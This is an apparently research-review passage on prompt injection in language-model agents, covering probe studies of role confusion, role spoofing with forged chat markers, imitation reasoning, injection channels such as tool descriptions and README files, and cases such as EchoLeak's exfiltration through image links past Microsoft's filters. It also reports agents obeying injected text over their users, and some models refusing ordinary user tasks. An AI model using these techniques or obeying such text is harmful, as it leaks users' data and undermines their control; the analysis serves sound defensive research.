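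A larger test reproduced the conditions of an indirect prompt injection by putting the users' messages from 200 real conversations under a tool label. Userness would have dropped to about zero in a model that tracked labels, but it was 76% in Qwen3-30B-A3B, 79% in Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano, 85% in gpt-oss-120b and 88% in gpt-oss-20b. Toolness never exceeded 20%. The label did have a small effect, since Userness in gpt-oss-20b was 99.7% when the same messages carried the correct label.

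Position was the dominant cue for the system role. Ye and colleagues scrambled the turns of unlabelled conversations and inserted a properly labelled system message 100 tokens in. In gpt-oss-20b, the unlabelled text at the very start had a Systemness close to 100%, while the real system message had about 5%. This might explain why system prompts become less effective as they get longer.

The probe also helped predict whether a model would follow the system or the user instruction in 160 conflicts taken from *Control Illusion*. The ratio of Systemness to Userness had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for length alone. AUC is the chance that a measure ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

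### Confusion and obedience

To connect these readings to attacks, Ye and colleagues had an agent running on gpt-oss-20b summarise web pages. Each page hid an identically worded command telling the agent to upload a file of simulated credentials to an outside server. The text around the command varied across 212 templates, for instance by attributing it to the user, to a tool or to nobody. The probe measured Userness on the command's own tokens, before the model responded to the page. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest.

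Templates that named the user as the source tended to produce high Userness, and they might have worked better for some unrelated reason. The researchers therefore fitted a regression that accounts for the stated source:

log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 (if the template names the user) − 0.64 (if it names a tool)

Among attempts with the same stated source, each increase of ten percentage points in Userness multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. The probe evidently measures something beyond the template's wording. But all 1,000 attempts used the same model and the same command.

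In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues tested writing style as the cue. A reasoning model normally acts on its own private reasoning, and they found that models relied in the same way on outside text that imitated it. Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of 313 harmful requests when the requests were sent alone. When the user's message also contained imitation reasoning, average compliance was about 60%. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones, which suggests that the models did not evaluate the arguments.

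The researchers then had another model rewrite the imitations to keep the argument but remove the style, and their success rate fell from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, the average probability that the probe assigned to the reasoning role fell from 79% to 29%. The model's genuine reasoning scored 68%, less than the original imitations. This is good evidence that style affects obedience, but weaker evidence that it does so through the signal the probe measures, because rewriting the text changes many things inside the model at once.

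Ye and colleagues think current models resist injections mostly by recognising familiar attacks, which protects them only until someone finds a new wording. A model that recognised that a command came from a web page would be protected however the command was worded. Relying on familiar attacks also affects legitimate requests, because a model that has learned to distrust requests to upload files will distrust them from the user too. Ye and colleagues write that defence "will remain a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models achieve genuine role perception.

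### Content cues and structure cues

Edelman and colleagues divide the evidence a model might use into content cues, which are the meaning and style of a message, and structure cues, which are the markers, role names and layout around it. To separate the two kinds, they devised a test called "Who Said What". It places a conversation in the model's input, picks a few words that occur only once, and asks whether the message containing them was a tool result. The researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" and "No".

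The version with misleading content merges several real messages into one and leaves out the markers between them, so one speaker's words sit inside another's message. In the version with fake structure, every message is random web text, which gives no hint of the speaker, and imitation markers suggest the wrong speaker.

Models differed in what misled them. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong about misleading content but failed on fake structure. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made more mistakes on misleading content than on fake structure. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B got every misleading question wrong in both versions. Edelman and colleagues warn that the results depend on the question's wording, and that a model may use different cues in different settings.

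A separate check on Qwen3.5-27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B compared the models' answers about who spoke with how they acted, and the two matched. The models misattributed part of a tool result only when that part came from an injection that had succeeded against them.

To see how training produces these habits, the researchers trained a two-layer network on artificial conversations in which users and tools drew their words from different distributions. After ordinary training, the network relied on content and attended mostly to nearby words instead of markers. They then trained it on correct responses to tool messages filled with user-like words and user messages filled with tool-like words. The network switched from relying on content to relying on structure, but it treated imitation markers the same as real ones because nothing in the extra training distinguished them. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B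 gave a similar result, with little transfer from one kind of cue to the other. This could explain why recent models resist plainly worded injections but fail when the attack also imitates the layout of a conversation.

### Role spoofing with a control condition

Role spoofing uses both kinds of cue by imitating both a user's message and the markers around it in outside text. In Edelman and colleagues' own test environment, where user and attacker share one pool of tasks, the attack succeeded every time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, and in almost 99% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It succeeded least often against Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 72.5% of attempts.

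Results on the AgentDojo benchmark are harder to interpret, because some of its attack tasks are obviously malicious and a model might refuse them whoever asked. A low success rate could mean that the model identified the speaker or that it disliked the task. Edelman and colleagues therefore added a control condition in which the real user, once the original task was done, asked for the attacker's task. They used tasks from AgentDojo's workspace group, which covers office work such as email:

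| Model | Task carried out for the user | Task carried out for the injection | Injection rate as a share of user rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 22% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66% | 43% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 62% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50% | 48% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 45% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29% | 30% | 104% |

Claude Opus 5 obeyed the injection about half as often as Gemini 3 Pro. But it was just as reluctant to do these tasks for the user, so its lower rate reflects caution about the tasks rather than about who asked. The figure above 100% is within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 distinguished the speakers to some extent, obeying the injection about two-thirds as often as the user.

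These tests assume that the attacker can insert any characters into a tool result. Many tools "escape" their output, rewriting characters such as quotation marks and line breaks, which can spoil an imitation of a chat layout. Edelman and colleagues repeated the test with AgentDojo's default format, which escapes tool results. The attack still reached 87% of the user rate on GPT-5.4 but failed against Claude Opus 5. When they used JSON, another common format, with quotation marks and line breaks escaped, the attack reached 83% for GPT-5.4 and 84% for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5's resistance therefore seems to have come more from the format than from recognizing who was speaking.

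In Kariyappa and Suh's tests, by contrast, AgentDojo attacks almost never succeeded against GPT-5.3 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The results are not directly comparable because the models and set-ups differ, but the size of the gap suggests that resistance to standard attacks is a poor indicator of whether a model can identify the speaker.

### Whether role confusion causes obedience

A probe may detect information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can apply a technique called steering. They keep the text the same, add a chosen direction (a list of numbers as long as the activation) to the activations or subtract it from them, and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

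*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) applied this test to two models. In gpt-oss-20b, successful attacks had higher Userness than blocked ones at all 12 layers measured, and steering along the role direction changed how often attacks succeeded. In Qwen3-30B, Userness did not predict success, and steering along the role direction at a comparable strength made no difference. Steering along a different direction, which Russinovich derived by comparing injections that the model followed with ones it resisted, made attacks succeed less often on both models.

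The causal evidence for role confusion therefore comes from gpt-oss-20b, which is also the only model on which Ye and colleagues linked probe readings to attack success. They had measured 76% Userness for mislabelled user text in a version of Qwen3-30B, so a high reading does not show that perceived role governs what a model obeys. Even in gpt-oss-20b, the probe rated the injected passage as more like tool output than the legitimate record beside it in 96% of Russinovich's samples. On that evidence, successful injections are more user-like than failed ones, but an injection can succeed without the model fully mistaking it for the user's words.

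Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, found that Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B represent a related distinction, whether a sentence is an instruction to carry out or data to process. They put the same command after a request to execute it and after a request to summarise it, with and without quotation marks. In their strictest test, quotation marks went with one label in training and the opposite label in evaluation. A probe still reached an AUC of about 0.92 on both models, while a classifier given only length, punctuation and similar features did no better than guessing.

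It is less clear whether the difference controlled their actions. In simple tasks where Qwen-2.5-7B chose between a weather tool and a calculator, changing its activations along the instruction–data direction switched the choice in 82% to 98% of cases at layers 18 to 22, but never at layers 8 to 16. On AgentDojo attacks, changes along the same direction left the attack success rate near the original 34.6%. Using a direction fitted to examples of followed and resisted attacks in that setting lowered the rate to 21.2%. It seems that a model can distinguish instructions from data without this distinction determining whether an attack succeeds.

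The same gap appears in conflicts between the system message and the user. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu et al., 2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible constraints, such as answering in JSON and answering in plain prose. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts. Yet a probe on its activations predicted whether it would follow the system message or the user with 97% accuracy, balanced across the two outcomes. A classifier given only the conflicting constraints and the phrasing of the prompts reached 80%.

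The researchers then steered the model on four of the conflicts. The most effective direction raised obedience to the system message from 13% to 53%, while the direction that separated the outcomes most cleanly raised it only to 16%.

The probe detected which instruction Llama would follow, not who Llama took the speaker to be, so these results do not show that Llama recognised the system message's authority and overrode it. As Balp-Straffon and colleagues acknowledge, a model that sometimes follows the system and sometimes the user must represent that difference somewhere.

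### Whether style is enough, and for which models

Experiments suggest that models don't rely on style alone to judge who is speaking. Laddha and colleagues changed which instruction prevailed by moving an instruction or giving it a different role. They kept the wording of each instruction fixed, so style can't explain the change. Ye and colleagues' conclusion that, to a model, sounding like a role is indistinguishable from being one therefore seems too strong.

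An earlier attack wrapped its instructions in the model's own chat template and raised success on AgentDojo from 5.18% to 32.05%, but it changed the visible text and the special tokens together. Zhan and colleagues ran a stricter test, keeping every character the same and changing only whether a forged marker reached the model as a real special token or as several ordinary ones. They used InjecAgent, a benchmark that checks whether an agent calls the attacker's tool after reading a poisoned tool result. Encoding the marker as ordinary tokens lowered attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points in three of four model families. A control with the same number of extra tokens elsewhere in the tool result showed that the added length did not cause the drop.

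The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, behaved more as Ye and colleagues would predict. Its success rate fell by only 8 points, because it recognised the forged turn from the text while reasoning. When the researchers suppressed its reasoning, the drop grew to 50 points. Many models thus give real special tokens considerable authority, though imitations can also work. Ye and colleagues' experiments with stated sources and position also show that style is one of several cues, and its weight seems to vary between models.

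It is also unclear how far the probe results extend beyond the four open-weight models that Ye and colleagues examined, which have between 20 and 120 billion parameters. Outsiders cannot read the activations of closed models. Closed models do behave similarly, since imitation reasoning raised compliance with harmful requests to between 17% and 52% in the GPT-5 series, and role spoofing worked on several newer closed models. But this does not prove that a similar mechanism is responsible. Ye and colleagues also expect developers to train models to spot this particular forgery, so the success rates may soon be out of date.

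A model's size alone does not determine how much authority it gives the system message either. Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared how often a model followed the instruction in the system message with how often it followed the first instruction when the same two instructions were both in one user message. A positive difference means the system role adds authority. In Google's Gemma 4 family, the difference grew with size, from −3 percentage points in the smallest model to +19 and then +45 in the largest. In Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which is more than twice the size of that largest Gemma, it was −26 points, almost as low as in Llama-3.1-8B.

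### Injections without impersonation

Some injections succeed even when their source is not disguised. In Laddha and colleagues' experiments, tool results were labelled as tool results, yet some models followed instructions in them almost as often as the user's. Better recognition of the speaker might not have changed those outcomes.

Delegated authority is a clearer case. If the user tells an agent to follow the instructions in a document, and an attacker has edited the document, the agent can identify the source correctly and still do what the attacker wants. Russinovich leaves such attacks outside the scope of his defence because the user arguably asked the agent to obey the document. They make up 36 of the 180 AgentDojo cases he used. The internal signal that his method suppresses was weak or absent in these cases, which suggests that the model was not making the same mistake. Similarly,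 in the inbox example, if the user asks the assistant to deal with whatever the senders need, the assistant can know who wrote the email and still not know whether to forward the doctor's letter.

In another kind of attack, which Russinovich calls parameter manipulation, the agent uses the tool the user wanted but fills in a detail the attacker chose, such as the recipient of a payment. He groups this with role confusion, but his measurements fit that label poorly. Probes on the injected passage could not predict whether the attack would succeed (AUC 0.53). They could do so only once the model was writing the altered detail (AUC 0.82 to 0.90).

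In between, the model had typically quoted the injected sentence in its own reasoning and then adopted it. By that point the instruction was in text the model had written, so a model that followed the special tokens perfectly would correctly attribute that text to itself.

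## How the entry point changes whether a model obeys

An attacker can put the same instruction in a web page, a tool's description or the reply to a question the model has asked. Success rates differ widely between these channels, sometimes even for identical text. Models seem to obey most readily where they usually find instructions, although few experiments have changed only the channel.

### Who can write to each channel

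| Channel | Who can write to it | Why the model reads it | What makes its text look authoritative |
|---|---|---|---|
| User message | The user, and anyone whose text the user pastes in | It contains the request | The user role, which normally carries instructions |
| Retrieved document or web page | Anyone who can publish a page or add a file to the collection the model searches | It may answer the user's question | Its relevance to the question, and any official-sounding wording |
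| Tool output | The tool's operator, and anyone whose words the tool returns, such as the sender of an email | The model needs the result for its next step | The model requested it |
| Tool description | Whoever supplies the tool | It explains when and how to call the tool | It often sits beside the developer's rules, and honest descriptions also give orders |
| Project files and installation guides | The project's owner, and contributors whose changes the owner accepts | The user wants the software installed or changed | Following them is part of the task |
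| Saved memory | Usually the model, which may be summarising a stranger's text | It carries facts and preferences between conversations | It looks like a record of what the user wants |
| Answer to the model's question | The user, and anyone who can tamper with the reply on its way | It supplies a missing detail | The model expects it to help decide what to do |
| Message from another agent | Another model, which may have read an attacker's text | The agents share a task | It looks like a colleague's report or an order from the agent in charge |

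An attacker who relies on retrieval first has to get the model to find the text. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, repeated its instructions under many headings in one long email so that searches on different topics would find it. An attacker whose text is already in saved memory doesn't have this problem. The paper therefore lists memory and the configuration files of coding agents as places where an injection persists, separately from the channel through which it arrived.

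There are more channels than roles, so the software around the model has to assign a role to each channel, and it can assign the wrong one. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) used test accounts on live services to attack OpenClaw, an agent with access to a user's files, email and chat apps. When a stranger in a group chat addressed the agent and asked for something harmful, all five models they tried complied in all 15 cases. OpenClaw had put the group's messages under the user role. Even a model that followed the special tokens perfectly would have taken the stranger for the user, so the software was at least partly at fault.

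Zhao and colleagues also put the same ten kinds of wording and five goals in emails, a local file and a public web post. GLM-5 carried out 50% of the attacks in the file, 6% of those in emails and none of those in the web post. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the rates were 34%, 20% and zero. The file's name, "handoff_todo.txt", may have made its contents look like tasks to carry out. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted nearly all of these attacks but, like the other models, complied in the group chat.

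Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, found a similar spread in another agent framework, where all the outside text arrived as tool output. They tested 16 kinds of content on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 455 runs for each kind in each of two formats. Attacks in skills (reusable sets of instructions an agent loads for a type of task) succeeded in 14.3% of runs as plain text and 16.0% as files. The rates were 4.4% to 5.1% for web pages and 2.4% to 4.6% for configuration files. The format mattered most for instructions written in invisible characters, which never succeeded as plain text but succeeded in 25.5% of runs when the software extracted them from a file.

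### The same text in a user message and in a tool

An attacker who supplies a tool can hide instructions in its description, a method called tool poisoning. The agent's software loads the descriptions of all available tools before the model calls any of them, so the attack can work even if the poisoned tool never runs. In the inbox example, the user might install a calendar tool whose description contains an instruction to replace the recipient of every outgoing email with the attacker's address. When the user next asks the assistant to send a message, the model could call the genuine mail tool with that address.

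In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) measured how much the channel matters by putting the same malicious text in a user message and in a tool. The text consisted of an order and an excuse for it. They ran 98 cases three times each on ten open-weight models. For the tool channel, the text was in a tool's description in 50 cases and in a tool's output in 24. In the remaining 24, one tool's description contained an order about using another tool.

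Their Safety Asymmetry Score for a model M is the difference between two attack success rates (ASR):

SAS(M) = ASR(tool) − ASR(user message)

A positive score means that the model obeyed the text more often when it came through a tool. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b obeyed in 47.3% of attempts through a tool and 12.2% through the user message, which gives a score of +35.0 percentage points. But the model could call tools only in the tool condition. In the user-message condition it could only reply in words, and a judge model decided whether the reply complied.

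Syed and Yasaei therefore added a control that makes the same tools available in both conditions and counts a success only if the model makes the attacker's tool call:

SAS_trust(M) = ASR(tool) − ASR(user message, same tools available)

With the control, gpt-oss-120b's score is 139/294 − 108/294, or 47.3% − 36.7%, about +10.5 points. More than two-thirds of its original score came from the presence of tools. Qwen3-Next-80B's score changed even more, falling from +25.5 to −42.2, because the model obeyed the user message in 16.0% of attempts without tools and 83.7% with them.

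Five of the models were "agent-native", meaning that their makers advertise tool or agent use as a goal of training, and five were general-purpose. The controlled score averaged −11.6 points for the agent-native models and −35.8 for the general-purpose ones. On average, both groups gave less weight to text from a tool than to the same text from the user, but the difference was smaller for the agent-native models. Individual scores varied widely. Only gpt-oss-120b scored clearly above zero, while two of the agent-native models, at −26.5 and −42.2, scored more like the general-purpose ones.

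The score measures a difference in trust, so it is a weak measure of a model's safety. A model that obeyed every attack would score zero, as would one that refused them all. Qwen3-235B scored −26.5 but still obeyed text from tools in 59.2% of attempts, more than any other model. Obeying the user message is also not clearly a failure, since users are entitled to redirect their own emails.

Syed and Yasaei also put the text in the system message, where it succeeded in 49.7% of attempts on agent-native models and 56.5% on general-purpose ones, compared with about 41% through tools. They regard this ranking as expected. However, when tools were available, the text succeeded even more often in the user message (52.5% and 77.7%, respectively), although the system message is supposed to take priority. Perhaps models treat an order in the user message as part of the task, but one in the system message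 as competing with it.

### Tool descriptions and tool outputs

The largest gap was between tool descriptions and tool outputs. Attacks on agent-native models succeeded 53.3% of the time when placed in a tool's description and 6.7% when placed in its output. On general-purpose models, the rates were 46.0% and 16.7%. Syed and Yasaei conclude that models treat descriptions as instructions and outputs as data.

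The description attacks and output attacks were different cases with different wording, however, so the channel may not explain the whole gap. The published counts allow a partial check, because each set of attacks also ran in the user message with the same tools available:

| | Description attacks: in user message | Description attacks: in description | Output attacks: in user message | Output attacks: in output |
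|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-native models | 60.4% | 53.3% | 26.1% | 6.7% |
| General-purpose models | 90.1% | 46.0% | 43.3% | 16.7% |

On agent-native models, the description attacks lost about an eighth of their success when they moved out of the user message, while the output attacks lost about three-quarters. The channel seems to matter for these models, but the description attacks were stronger to begin with. The difference was much smaller on general-purpose models, where the description attacks lost about half of their success and the output attacks about three-fifths. This comparison is imperfect because, even in the user message, the output attacks appeared as quoted material, such as an email to summarise, which a model could still treat as content rather than as instructions.

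The success of a description attack depends partly on whether the model can call the tool described. When the same description appeared as catalogue text for a tool that the model could not call, success on agent-native models fell from 53.3% to 25.5%, even though the attacks never needed that tool to run. The choice of tools also matters. On MCPTox, an existing set of description attacks built around real tools, the same ten models obeyed in 1.8% to 20.8% of cases, compared with 16% to 73% for Syed and Yasaei's own attacks. The models ranked in a broadly similar order on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.62.

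The channel also affects how a model represents malicious text internally. In gpt-oss-120b, linear probes distinguished malicious prompts from harmless ones with at least 94% accuracy when trained and tested on the same channel. In the middle layers, probes trained on user messages and tested on tool descriptions, or the reverse, were on average no better than guessing. A probe-based monitor trained only on user messages might therefore miss the same malicious text in a tool description.

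### Documents that the user wants followed

Someone who asks an agent to install a program usually wants it to follow the README, the introductory file that comes with most software projects. An agent that ignored such files would be of little use for installing software, but one that follows them may also follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker might own the project, contribute a change to its documentation or write a page that the README links to. *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "Trusted Executor Dilemma".

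Kao and colleagues collected README files from 500 projects and added orders to send private data elsewhere. They gave the files to Anthropic's computer-use agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An attack counted as a success only if the data reached an outside server the researchers controlled. The success rate was as high as 85%. Direct orders worked better than suggestions, which the agent tended to skip as optional. The programming language and the position of the order in the file made little difference.

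The requested action mattered more. When the README itself contained the order, the agent uploaded the file to an online service in six of seven trials but emailed it in only one of seven. Kao and colleagues suggest that training has made the model less likely to obey orders to send email, but not orders to perform equivalent file operations. Uploads succeeded in all seven trials when the order was one or two links away from the README, and in three of seven when it was four links away. With so few trials, the apparent benefit of hiding the order behind a link could easily be chance.

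Kao and colleagues also tested four other models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a simulation that counted as compliance any call to a function that would leak data. Compliance ranged from 46% to 79%. All of these models are now old. The researchers did not test the same instructions in another channel, so their results cannot show how much of the success came from the README's authority.

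A user who asks a model to install software has delegated the steps needed to install it, and those rarely include uploading private files. The model should therefore disregard an instruction in an installation guide to upload such files, just as it should disregard a stranger's instruction in an email. This is difficult because honest installation guides also contain shell commands and remote addresses, so the model has to judge what each command is for.

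People can miss these lines too. Fifteen participants with technical backgrounds each reviewed three of the altered files, and none identified the planted instructions, although the researchers had asked them to comment on clarity rather than look for attacks.

### Replies to the model's own questions

A careful agent asks when a request lacks an essential detail, such as the recipient of a payment. In *ASPI*, Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking makes the agent easier to attack. They built 728 scenarios from AgentDojo's tasks and removed from each request one detail that the agent could not find for itself. The agent could ask for the detail by calling a tool, and the reply came back as that tool's output. In the attack, the reply contained both the missing detail and the attacker's request.

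| Model | Attack in an ordinary tool output, complete request | Attack in the reply to a question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 24.3% |
| o3 | 1.8% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 35.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 63.1% |

Claude Opus 4.7 stayed near zero in both conditions. For most of the ten models, success rose substantially.

This reply is hard to place in any ranking based on roles. It is labeled as a tool output, which ranks lowest, but it is supposed to contain the user's words. A model that ignored every instruction in a tool output would also ignore the user's answer.

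The increase could come from the act of asking or from the channel that carries the answer. To separate the two, Sehwag and colleagues also ran the ordinary tool-output attack in conversations where the agent had asked a question. If T is the success rate of that attack with a complete request, T′ is its rate after a question, and R is the rate for an attack in the reply, then

R − T = (T′ − T) + (R − T′)

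For Gemini 3.1 Pro, T′ − T was only about 2.6 of the 23 points. It was close to zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and negative for DeepSeek V3.2 and the two Qwen3 models. Asking a question therefore has no consistent effect on its own, and most of the increase comes from R − T′.

That term includes a change of wording as well as a change of channel. A language model playing the user wrote each reply to fit the agent's question and worked the attacker's goal into the answer. The attacks in ordinary tool outputs followed AgentDojo's standard protocol, and models may have learned to recognise them. The threat also requires an attacker who can alter the reply before it reaches the agent, which is usually harder than sending an email.

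Asking a clarifying question can also protect an agent. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), GPT-5 often responded to an injection with a question instead of acting on it, which stopped attacks that relied on the agent working alone. A question helps when the real user answers it, but it creates a new opening for an attacker who can alter the reply.

### Messages between agents and shared memory

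When several agents work together, an attacker's text can reach one of them through another. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested 14 methods of attack on a system of six agents that analyses financial documents. One agent, the orchestrator, divides up the work, and the others do jobs such as retrieving documents, running code and checking compliance. An attack succeeded if it made an agent act outside its permitted role:

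| Category | Methods | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 3 | The user's text imitates a system-level instruction | 19% |
| Tool outputs | 4 | A retrieved document contains orders | 43% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | A compromised agent's answer contains orders for the agent that receives it | 31% |
| Cascading through the orchestrator | 3 | The orchestrator sends sensitive work to an agent without the necessary safeguards | 28% |

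These figures are closer to a worst case than to any one model's behaviour. Paul and Nandy ran every method on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and reported the highest of the three rates for each method. They used 50 attack texts per method and rewrote those that failed in early rounds.

*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) shows that the channel can also affect how far an agent gets with an attacker's plan. The study used a simulated kitchen in which GPT-4o-mini directed one or more robots. A planner split the task into steps, an actor chose each robot's next action, and a verifier checked progress. The attacker's text appeared either in the task instruction or in a robot's observations, as if the robot had read a printed notice.

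The short plan was to break a mug and an egg. The long one had four dependent steps: pick up a knife, open the microwave, put the knife inside and close the door. The table gives the average share of the attacker's steps that the robot completed over five runs:

| Style of the attack | Short plan, task instruction | Short plan, observations | Long plan, task instruction | Long plan, observations |
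|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims system authority | 50% | 50% | 35% | 25% |
| False notice about the kitchen | 60% | 70% | 40% | 15% |
| Commands in the robot's own format | 60% | 70% | 60% | 5% |

For these styles, the channel barely affected how far the robot got with the short plan, but the robot got much further with the long plan when it came in the task instruction. Nagaraja and colleagues argue that this is because the planner reads the task instruction and builds the attacker's steps into its plan, while observations reach only the actor. Their later tests complicate this explanation, because the planner picked up an attack from one robot's observations in three of five runs and wrote subtasks such as breaking the mug.

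In those later tests, attacks also spread between robots. With two robots, Alice and Bob, a false notice in Alice's observations led Bob to take harmful actions in all five runs, but a notice in Bob's observations never affected Alice. Nagaraja and colleagues say this is because Alice's observations come first in the shared prompt, and the model has already chosen Alice's action by the time it reads Bob's. That explanation seems unlikely, since the model reads the whole prompt before choosing any action. The order may still matter for some other reason.

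When the researchers gave each robot its own call to the model, a notice in Alice's observations no longer affected Bob's actions. But the robots still shared a memory, and a more elaborate notice reached Bob through it. The notice said the egg was contaminating the food Bob had to move, which made breaking the egg seem useful for the task. This claim entered the shared memory in all five runs and appeared in Bob's reasoning in four. In one run, Bob broke the egg after finishing the assigned task. This is limited evidence about memory in general, because the notes lasted for only one episode.

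### Where the studies agree and conflict

The studies differ in their models, in their size and in whether the agent's actions had real effects:

| Study | Models | Size | Actions | Same text in each channel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syed and Yasaei | Ten open-weight models | 98 cases, three runs each | Simulated | Yes for user message and tool; no for description and output |
| Kao and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet; four others in simulation | 500 files; 7 trials per action and link depth | Real transfers to a test server | Only one channel |
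| Sehwag and colleagues | Ten, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 728 scenarios | Simulated | Same goal, but new wording in the reply |
| Paul and Nandy | Three from 2024 | 50 attack texts per method | Six-agent test system | No |
| Nagaraja and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 5 runs per condition | Simulated | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | Five, including Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 to 50 cases per group of channels | Live test accounts | Yes for emails, files and web posts |
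| Ying and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 455 runs per channel and format | Simulated | Same goals and methods |

In most of the more closely matched comparisons, attacks were more successful in the channel that normally carries the agent's instructions. They did better in user messages than in tools, in a to-do file than in a web post, in skills than in web pages and, for long plans, in a task instruction than in an observation. Configuration files are an exception, because they also direct how software behaves, yet attacks in them did no better than attacks in web pages.

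Attacks in user messages had the lowest success rate in Paul and Nandy's study but some of the highest in the others. In Sehwag and colleagues' tests, they succeeded more than 60% of the time even on some models that almost never obeyed instructions in tool outputs. The studies count different things as success. Paul and Nandy's attacks had to push an agent beyond the role its developer had set. In the other tests, text in the user's message could legitimately set the task, so a model that followed it may have been right to do so.

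Paul and Nandy's results on tools also conflict with Syed and Yasaei's. Their attacks succeeded 42% of the time through tool descriptions and 48% through retrieved documents, so they found no sign that models trust descriptions more. Rewriting failed attacks would tend to even out the success rates, since the harder channels would get more rewriting. Reporting only the highest rate among three models could also hide a difference between channels. Neither study includes the leading closed models of 2026, so the size of the gap in those models is unknown.

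The attacker's goal can matter more than the channel. In Ying and colleagues' tests on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, attacks that only had to make the model print a particular phrase succeeded in 35.7% of runs, compared with 2.5% for attacks that required an action, such as sending an email or transferring money.

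## How deployed systems have been harmed

A model that obeys a stranger's text does not always cause harm. To do so, an attack has to complete a chain of four links:

1. Entry. Hostile text reaches the model through one of its channels.
2. Adoption. The model treats the text as an instruction to carry out.
3. Use of a power. The model does something its permissions allow, such as searching a mailbox or running a command.
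4. Effect. Information leaves the system, or something changes, such as a file or a household device.

In the inbox example, the stranger's email arrives, and the model treats the sentence about the doctor's letter as an instruction. It opens the letter with its mail-reading tool and sends it to the outside address. Preventing any one of these steps stops the attack. A filter could remove the email before the model reads it, or the model could recognise that the user only wanted a summary. The assistant could also have no access to old letters, or the mail tool could refuse to send to unknown addresses.

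Most public cases are demonstrations by researchers, who attack their own accounts and report the flaw to the company. These show that every link can fail in a real product, but not that criminals have exploited the flaw. The last column below therefore counts only what happened outside researchers' tests:

| Case | Made public | Entry point | Power | Known effect outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
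| GitLab | February 2025 | Undisclosed | Reading private issues | None |
| EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot | June 2025 | Email | Reading an employee's mail and files | None |
| Google's Gemini assistants | August 2025 | Calendar invitation, email or shared document | Controlling apps and household devices | None |
| Résumé screening | September 2025 | Hidden text in a résumé | Scoring applicants | Applicants tried it; no known benefit |
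| Cline, a coding assistant | February 2026 | Title of a bug report | Running commands | An altered release with about 4,000 downloads |
| Claude for Chrome | July 2026 | Forged click | Reading mail, documents and calendar | None reported |
| MemGhost, in two agent systems | July 2026 | Email | Writing to saved memory | None reported |
| Alibaba Cloud's command-line tool | December 2026 | Error message | Reading details of the user's computer | No agent known to have complied |

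### Stealing data through an image request

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and files. In January 2025 the company Aim Security built an attack on it called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe how it worked in *EchoLeak*. The attacker would send an employee an email that read like an ordinary business request, which got it past Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot would retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the instructions in it.

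The third link was easy for the attacker because Copilot could already read whatever the employee could. The fourth was harder because Copilot could not send email, so the attacker's instructions made it put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software requests such images automatically, which sent the data out without the employee clicking anything.

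Microsoft had two safeguards against this. One removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in a less common format. The other blocked images from unapproved sites, but one of the approved sites was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request. The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

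*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product. That attack also began with an email and ended with inbox data inside a web address, but the user had to click the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, but six months later Aim Security had a version that needed no click.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak vulnerability on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published the details on 11 June. Microsoft rated the vulnerability's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). These scores measure how bad an attack could be, and Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate what happened when they call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection being "weaponized" to take data from a live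 product.

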